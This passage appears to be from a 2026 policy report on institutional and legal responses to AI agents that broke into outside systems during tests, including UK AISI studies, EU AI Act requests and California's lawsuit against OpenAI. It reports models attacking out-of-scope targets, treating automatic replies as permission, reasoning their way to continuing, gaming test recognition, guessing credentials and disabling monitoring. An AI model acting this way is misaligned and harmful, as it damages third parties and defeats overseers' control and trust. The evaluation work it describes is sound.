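They then took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This clearer instruction reduced attacks by GPT-6 Astra from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval.

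GPT-6 Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking, so it might behave better on the real internet. But some of its suspicions were wrong. It once called a string of characters fake because it had counted 63 of them when there were 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

On 23 October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer. The researchers restarted the original run just before the malicious submission, with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far, so the researchers could edit the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits Mythos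 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm somebody, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They concluded that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use these tools keep such files too. The evidence is indirect, because it comes largely from what the model wrote about itself.

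The researchers also ran the 100 scenarios on eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
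| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising the test. As models get better at recognising tests, measurements made over time become harder to interpret, which is a serious problem for a body whose main contribution is a series of such measurements.

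The institute can now repeat the test whenever a company gives it a new model, and the July incident will come up each time. It was able to study its own incident in such detail because it held the full transcripts, whereas OpenAI holds the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The most thorough work a public body has published on the events of July 2026 is therefore about one of the less famous cases.

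### Coverage and policy in Britain

The August report drew immediate press coverage, including Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Scientific American highlighted the institute's judgement that it had not seen a clearer case of an agent deceiving a real person without being told to. Eight weeks later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) connected the new results to the July incidents and a more recent break-in in Australia. This coverage was modest compared with that of the Hugging Face story, but the new results gave journalists a reason to return to the July incidents after two months.

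On 1 December the institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

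The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The range had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, published advice alongside the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and take offline any old systems they can't maintain, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported. He conceded that the advice wasn't new. The centre can reach far more organisations than a research institute, so the partnership gives UK AISI's results some practical use, though neither body can make a company follow the advice.

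The December results kept AI hacking in the news, but they measured what models can do when told to attack. The problem in July was that models attacked targets nobody had given them, and only the September and October studies addressed that.

On 12 October ministers said they were preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems and examining stronger legal protections. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Budget on 28 October gave the institute another £120 million, half the size of its 2025 award. It also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

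The institute's findings probably contributed to the new funding, but there were other causes too. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the government outlined the package two days after organisations around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had asked for more money for the institute (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave investors' confidence as one reason for the funding.

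Almost all of the October measures were spending. The only hint of new law was the promise to examine legal protections. The new unit is the measure most closely related to the July incidents, and its creation suggests that ministers saw investigating other people's incidents as a separate job from testing models.

### What the institute can't do

UK AISI sees only what companies agree to show it, so it can't demand OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack. Even in its own case it needed Anthropic's cooperation, and the two had to agree on who could read the unredacted transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's training had rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

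The institute also cannot impose a fine or delay a release. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and OpenAI included results from an early version of the supply-chain test in the model's published safety document. OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model, and it did so despite the results. That may have been reasonable, since the researchers thought OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

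An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access could also be reluctant to publish bad news about them. There is little sign of this so far. UK AISI published unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards afterwards. Companies get expert testing that they can advertise, but nobody knows how a company would react to a finding that threatened a profitable release.

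### The American centre

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's orders. In April 2024 the institute agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, and late that year the two tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, examine AI systems from hostile countries, and represent American interests against burdensome regulation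 abroad. Lutnick justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the centre was becoming the industry's main contact in government, whereas the institute it replaced had been meant to work with academics and civil society as well. She acknowledged that it had already been hard to get bias and discrimination onto that institute's agenda.

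In July 2025 CAISI's staff worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of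 models.

The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had just signed, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. A White House spokeswoman called the work "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group a job that the centre already did. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's power. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment.

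The American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Both steps went further than anything UK AISI can do. But Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline, yet the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. Nobody in the government had a legal duty to listen to the centre.

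The one exception to the halt came in July, when UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Otherwise the halt covered the months when people wanted to know about the models behind the July incidents, and in August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. That month CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department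 had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

In November, the Associated Press followed with a story based partly on accounts from two former officials. The version ABC News carried, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST filling in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In July, Transformer had put UK AISI's budget at almost six times the US centre's and estimated that it had more than three times the staff.

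Critics of the move told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since the centre's trouble in the summer was that decision-makers could ignore it. But private briefings leave journalists and legislators without published findings to compare with the next incident. A later president could also reassign the staff, which is one argument for the bill that would establish the centre in law.

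The British institute has also had a new name, a narrower remit and several leaders. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott in 2025, and by December 2026 it had a chief executive, Henry de Zoete. It kept publishing throughout. More money and steadier political support probably explain much of the difference. It may also help that most of the companies it tests are foreign, so an embarrassing result does less harm to a British minister than it would to an American one.

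### The network and Australia's institute

Several governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met that November in San Francisco, with ten members including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint exercises, such as one in 2025 that tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information.

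Shared methods make results from different countries easier to compare, so one institute can continue work that another has to stop. But the network is a forum for specialists and has no authority over companies. It met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's post about the meeting, published two days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, describes its purpose as setting out best practice in evaluation.

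Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. In May 2026 the institute agreed with UK AISI to collaborate on testing methods and share research findings. Four months later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Australian officials can examine the portal's logs, but OpenAI holds the record of what the agent was trying to do.

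## Investigations by regulators, prosecutors and legislatures

OpenAI holds the records of what its agents were trying to do when they broke into Hugging Face. A testing institute can only ask to see those records, but a regulator or prosecutor with an open case can demand them, and a company that refuses risks a fine or a lawsuit. While the case is open, the regulator or prosecutor also has to return to the event each time the company replies.

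By early December 2026, two offices were publicly known to have made formal demands over the July incidents. The European Commission's AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it. Neither office had obtained a ruling or imposed a fine.

### The AI Office's powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order them to correct problems and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

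The Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a developer to supply documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

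The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking the underlying duties, ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. The fines of up to 7 per cent mentioned in some press reports are for other offences, such as using AI in ways the Act bans. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The developer can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

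Outsiders have few ways to make the AI Office act. Article 89 gives a right of complaint to downstream providers, meaning businesses that build a developer's model into their own products. If an escaped agent enters a company's systems, that company has this right only if it is also a downstream provider. The Commission has also set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the office to systemic risks, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The Act does not provide for citizen suits like the one the Natural Resources Defense Council used to force EPA to list lead.

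Legal powers do not guarantee access either. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express reported in early October that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the United States imposed export controls, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The AI Office had about 125 staff at the time. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought that was nowhere near enough.

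### From briefings to formal questions

On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already briefed the Commission on their incidents, would send more information, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Little of this contact was visible from outside. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had just complained that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence". AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission also announced on 31 July that the AI Office would get 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

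The AI Office took the first formal step 27 days after the powers began. According to Mondaq, it sent its first requests for information on 29 August, in two sets. One set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. It covered security, testing by outside experts, and how developers monitor their models after release.

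OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests from the AI Office, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays more of that report. The AI Office sent the requests because it judged the documents that the companies had already handed over voluntarily to be insufficient. Its security questions included whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The July break-ins probably shaped that question, though the requests were not about any one incident.

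On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel. The Commission said the experts discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, opened the meeting. She mentioned losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Five days later she told an audience in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules.

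On Friday 6 November, the Commission followed up with questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen disclosed these questions to journalists in Lisbon the next week and said that both companies had already answered the earlier requests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on a small French technology site.

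The Commission most likely sent each company two requests, a general one in late August and one about the incidents on 6 November, but press accounts disagree about when the questioning began. KultureGeek also counts two requests. Virkkunen is the best source for the November date because the AI Office answers to her. Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission had contacted both companies in October about the break-ins. That may refer to an informal approach between the two requests, or Bloomberg's anonymous sources may have misremembered the date. Punto Informatico also placed the requests in October and linked them to the scientific panel's advice, but the subjects it lists are those of the August requests, which drew wide notice only after Virkkunen's speeches in October.

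October headlines about an EU "investigation" were also premature. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. That would make the matter harder to drop quietly, because the Commission would have publicly committed to deciding whether each company had broken the law.

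The Commission was under pressure from both sides over that decision. In November three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with every step the Act allows, up to fines and removing models from the market. President Trump had warned, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six-month period ends at the start of February 2027.

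### Does the AI Act cover models under test?

The Commission could lose a case against either company on the preliminary question of whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. All the break-ins happened during tests, and an unreleased research model played the main part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. They had a reason to stress the gap, because they were objecting to the EU's decision to shelve separate AI liability rules. But Constantin reports that lawyers also told journalists the exemption puts testing out of reach, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found legal experts questioning how far the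 Commission's powers extend.

The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against a provider whose loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The two statements differ on when the law starts to apply, but both would cover an agent that escapes.

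The wording of Article 55 supports the Commission. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing, selling and using them. The word "developing" would have little effect if this duty covered nothing a company did before release. Bloomberg's sources described the theory of the case similarly, as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption is weakest for a model that was already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

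The companies also have good textual arguments. The exemption covers "any" research, testing or development activity before release, and it has no provision ending it if a model escapes. The Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, which an accidental escape is not. A company could also accept that Article 55 covers risks from development but argue that it does so only for models the company later sells.

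Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will have to show an effect in Europe. Hugging Face is an American company, which may be why the AI Office asked in November which incidents had affected the EU. The July break-ins also took place before the Commission gained the power to issue fines in August. The duties already applied, but a company might still object to a fine for earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid that objection by concentrating on what the companies have done since August, which its November questions covered.

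The AI Office has still got answers despite the dispute, because a company that ignores a request risks a fine even if it is confident of winning in court. The AI Act is also not the only law available. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that the EU has separate rules on cybersecurity and data protection. If a company takes the Commission to court, the judges may need years to decide, and officials and lawyers will have to keep working on the July incidents until they do.

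### California's case against OpenAI

California attorney general Rob Bonta already had leverage over OpenAI before the Hugging Face hack. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement with it that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, reported in early September that he had opened an investigation. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

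The California attorney general announced a subpoena of OpenAI on 30 September. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, it was part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents at the company. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Some reports date the subpoena to October, probably because OpenAI responded publicly on 1 October.

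Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it tests its models and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which in California means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

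The complaint's main factual argument is that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, against its own internal policies. The complaint also cites later discoveries, including agents that got into foreign government databases of health information and agents that obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

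The complaint's caption lists the statutes behind its two claims, and SB 53 is not one of them. It could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats breaking another statute as an unlawful business practice. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Bonta accuses OpenAI of neglecting similar duties. But the July break-in fell far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, and Cal OES had already said the company did not have to report it. Bonta avoided those difficulties by using older and broader laws.

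That choice makes the penalties smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count differently, for example by the number of people whom a statement misled, and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Its request for an injunction could matter most, because a judge who ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models might supervise the company for years. Public nuisance cases can be very long. One that California counties and cities brought against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

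The complaint also repeats OpenAI's admission of over 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. California Attorney General Bonta says his office can't tell, because OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

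OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

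The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into systems without authorization, and California has not sued them over it. However, OpenAI's case involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI also says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, while Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records. The 2025 agreement also gave Bonta a closer relationship with OpenAI than with the others. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

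### Other inquiries

Many other official actions against OpenAI have little to do with the July incidents. The Florida Attorney General sued the company on 1 June, seven weeks before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, especially children. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit has ten counts, names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Counting all the state cases against the company as work on loss of control would greatly overstate the attention that loss of control received.

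The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August were certainly responding to the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that Brenna Bird of Iowa led the group and that the letter covered all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion. Democrats won the Iowa attorney general's post in November, and Bird's successor, who will take office soon, may not want to continue what she began. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency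 From OpenAI*, stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the model was never on sale.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers' disclosure of safety incidents. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

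These promises concern the next Congress, and a change of majority does not guarantee attention to any particular incident. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some of the Democrats who expect to chair existing committees were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. The committees that oversee the Department of Homeland Security kept their shares of the subject for the same reason.

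Congress also had a newer scandal. The chief executive of a technology company resigned in November after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. He was due to testify before House and Senate panels in early December. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect his case to take up hearing time that might have gone to the summer's break-ins.

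A smaller initiative, a House caucus on AI safety, may last longer. Its more than two dozen members come from both parties and want it to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran chair the group. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, but its members plan to assess the causes of each incident and advise Congress on its response.

### Official attention month by month

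The table lists the main publicly known steps after OpenAI's statement of 21 July, with the new incidents and findings that came out in the same month.

| Month (2026) | Brussels | California | Elsewhere | New disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Companies brief officials | Attorney general's office in contact, by its own account | Bills in Congress, at least one of them drafted earlier | Anthropic's three break-ins |
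| August | Powers begin; first requests for information | Legislative hearing; Cal OES finds no duty to report | Letters from a House subcommittee and 15 attorneys general | UK AISI's own incident; METR's account of the attack |
| September | Commission examines OpenAI's report on a German wiki | Investigation; governor's order; subpoena | FTC inquiry confirmed | Google's three break-ins; Australian and US government sites |
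| October | Scientific panel meets | Agencies prepare recommendations | British Budget funds an incident unit | OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring |
| November | Questions about the incidents; companies reply | Lawsuit; recommendations for new law | House caucus on AI safety | More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI |
| Early December | Commission assesses replies and reportedly plans proceedings | Lawsuit pending | Democrats prepare inquiries | UK AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra |

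Official attention did not decline in these months. The legally binding steps came in August, September and November. The last two, the lawsuit and the questions about the incidents, were the most demanding. Neither office made a publicly known demand or filing in October, but both had work in progress.

The count treats a press statement the same as a lawsuit and omits work that officials did in private. The months it covers also fall short of the six-month mark, and public attention had not yet faded. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined two subjects, and some of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills. Even so, November was a bad time to look for evidence of what officials do after the public loses interest.

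### Why the espionage campaign got so much less

California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company's statement. By 11 March 2026, 118 days after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the House Homeland Security Committee had sent its letters and held one hearing, and no regulator or prosecutor is publicly known to have demanded documents about the campaign.

The harm done does not explain the difference in official response. The GTG-1002 hackers broke into a few organisations on purpose, whereas OpenAI's agents took little from Hugging Face while looking for test answers. The attacks on Mexican government agencies did far more damage than either, but officials hardly responded. The July incidents look worse only if severity means how poorly a developer controlled its own models.

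A better explanation is that in July there was someone investigators could hold responsible. Anthropic judged that the people behind GTG-1002 were working for the Chinese state, and no state attorney general can subpoena them. Anthropic had detected and exposed them itself, so the House committee invited it as a witness. In July, OpenAI's own models had done the damage. A consumer protection suit also needs a defendant who made promises to the public, and OpenAI had made many about its safeguards.

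Both stories became public because companies disclosed them, but Anthropic's account in November 2025 was complete from the start and almost the only one. In July 2026 the victim spoke first, and METR and others later added facts that OpenAI had left out, so officials could compare the accounts and ask about the gaps. Voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to have prevented questions from Brussels, since Anthropic found and announced its own cases and still received the same questions as OpenAI.

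The law had also changed, which matters for Europe but explains little of the difference in California. When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, the AI Office had no power to compel an answer from any model developer, so Brussels could not have done in 2025 what it did in 2026. SB 53 was then seven weeks from taking effect, but it has played no visible part in Bonta's suit beyond the debate about why it didn't apply. The suit depends on laws against unfair business practices and nuisances that were in force long before 2025.

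GTG-1002 was also the first case, so officials who heard about it had nothing to compare it with and no reason to expect more soon. The officials who dealt with Hugging Face had Anthropic's three cases to consider within ten days.

### How much new incidents contributed

The earliest responses, the two letters of early August and Bonta's original investigation, concerned only the attack on Hugging Face. Every major step since the middle of September has covered a series of incidents. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry, the scientific panel discussed losses of control at several companies, and the November questions included a request for a total. In the lawsuit, Bonta starts with Hugging Face but argues that OpenAI poses a continuing threat, citing later events as evidence. Without those events, his request for an injunction would rest on a single attack that OpenAI says it has already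 taken steps to prevent happening again.

New incidents therefore explain much of the cases' growth, but less of the timing in Brussels. The AI Office sent copyright requests to companies whose agents had not escaped on the same day as its safety requests, so the start of its powers on 2 August seems to have set the schedule. Its later requests followed from gaps it found in the replies. Google's disclosure in September gave the office more to ask about. Soares reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems by guessing credentials, which it treated as permitted in the test.

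The same was partly true in California. Bonta opened his investigation before Google's announcement, and before OpenAI admitted that its agents had interacted with American government websites. When he sued, one of his main complaints was that OpenAI had not answered his investigation's questions. His office says that, as a result, it still does not know the scope of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. An office with an open case can respond to a refusal with further action, whereas a committee that has held its one hearing has no further step pending.

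The investigations also produced news, beginning with the total of more than 80 losses of control. The AP report also cites less familiar findings from the complaint, such as OpenAI's admission that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The European Commission asked both companies for a count of their incidents. Any count they supplied on 24 November had not been made public by early December.

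## Legal basis, money and independence: which bodies last

The European Commission's questions and California's lawsuit can keep officials' attention on the July incidents for years, but only if the offices pursuing them keep their powers, staff and freedom to act. The main AI bodies are only about three years old. Institutions founded during a surge of interest may not last, although Downs thought they almost always persist. Congress replaced his own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, with a smaller agency in January 1975, less than three years after his article, and abolished that agency in 1981. Some of the Office's programmes, such as the preschool scheme Head Start, moved to other departments and still run.

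### How long American agencies survive

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common belief that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the organisations inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the earlier ones, about 15 per cent, had gone.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that this method favours survivors, because an agency founded in 1935 and closed in 1950, for example, appears in neither of Kaufman's two years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be less secure. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual* to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. On average, an agency's risk of closing was about 4 per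 cent a year.

The two men also counted different things. Lewis treats an agency as terminated if it loses its name, location and functions, even when most of its staff and work pass to another body. When the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four older narcotics agencies in 1973, they counted as four terminations, although the government was stepping up its work on drugs. After Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work. The federal government seems to reassign tasks quite often but rarely drop them. This is less reassuring for an AI incident than for a road programme, because the few people who know the case may not move with the task.

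Lewis's sample is a better guide to the AI bodies than Kaufman's 1923 group, because the AI bodies are new and Kaufman's agencies had already survived their early years. However, Lewis concedes that agencies created since 1946 may be unusually short-lived.

### Statutes, presidents and age

Lewis estimated how various conditions change an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. In his model each condition has a coefficient, and

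change in yearly risk = e^coefficient.

An agency that Congress created by statute runs about half the risk of being terminated of one that the executive created (coefficient −0.73, e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48). Kaufman had found no such difference. The risk rises by about two-thirds under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded, and it roughly doubles when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

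The US testing centre had all three disadvantages. The Commerce Department set it up without a statute, under a Democratic president and a divided government. By late January 2025 a Republican president had a Republican Congress. Compared with a statutory agency under a friendly president and a divided government, the model puts its yearly risk of closure at

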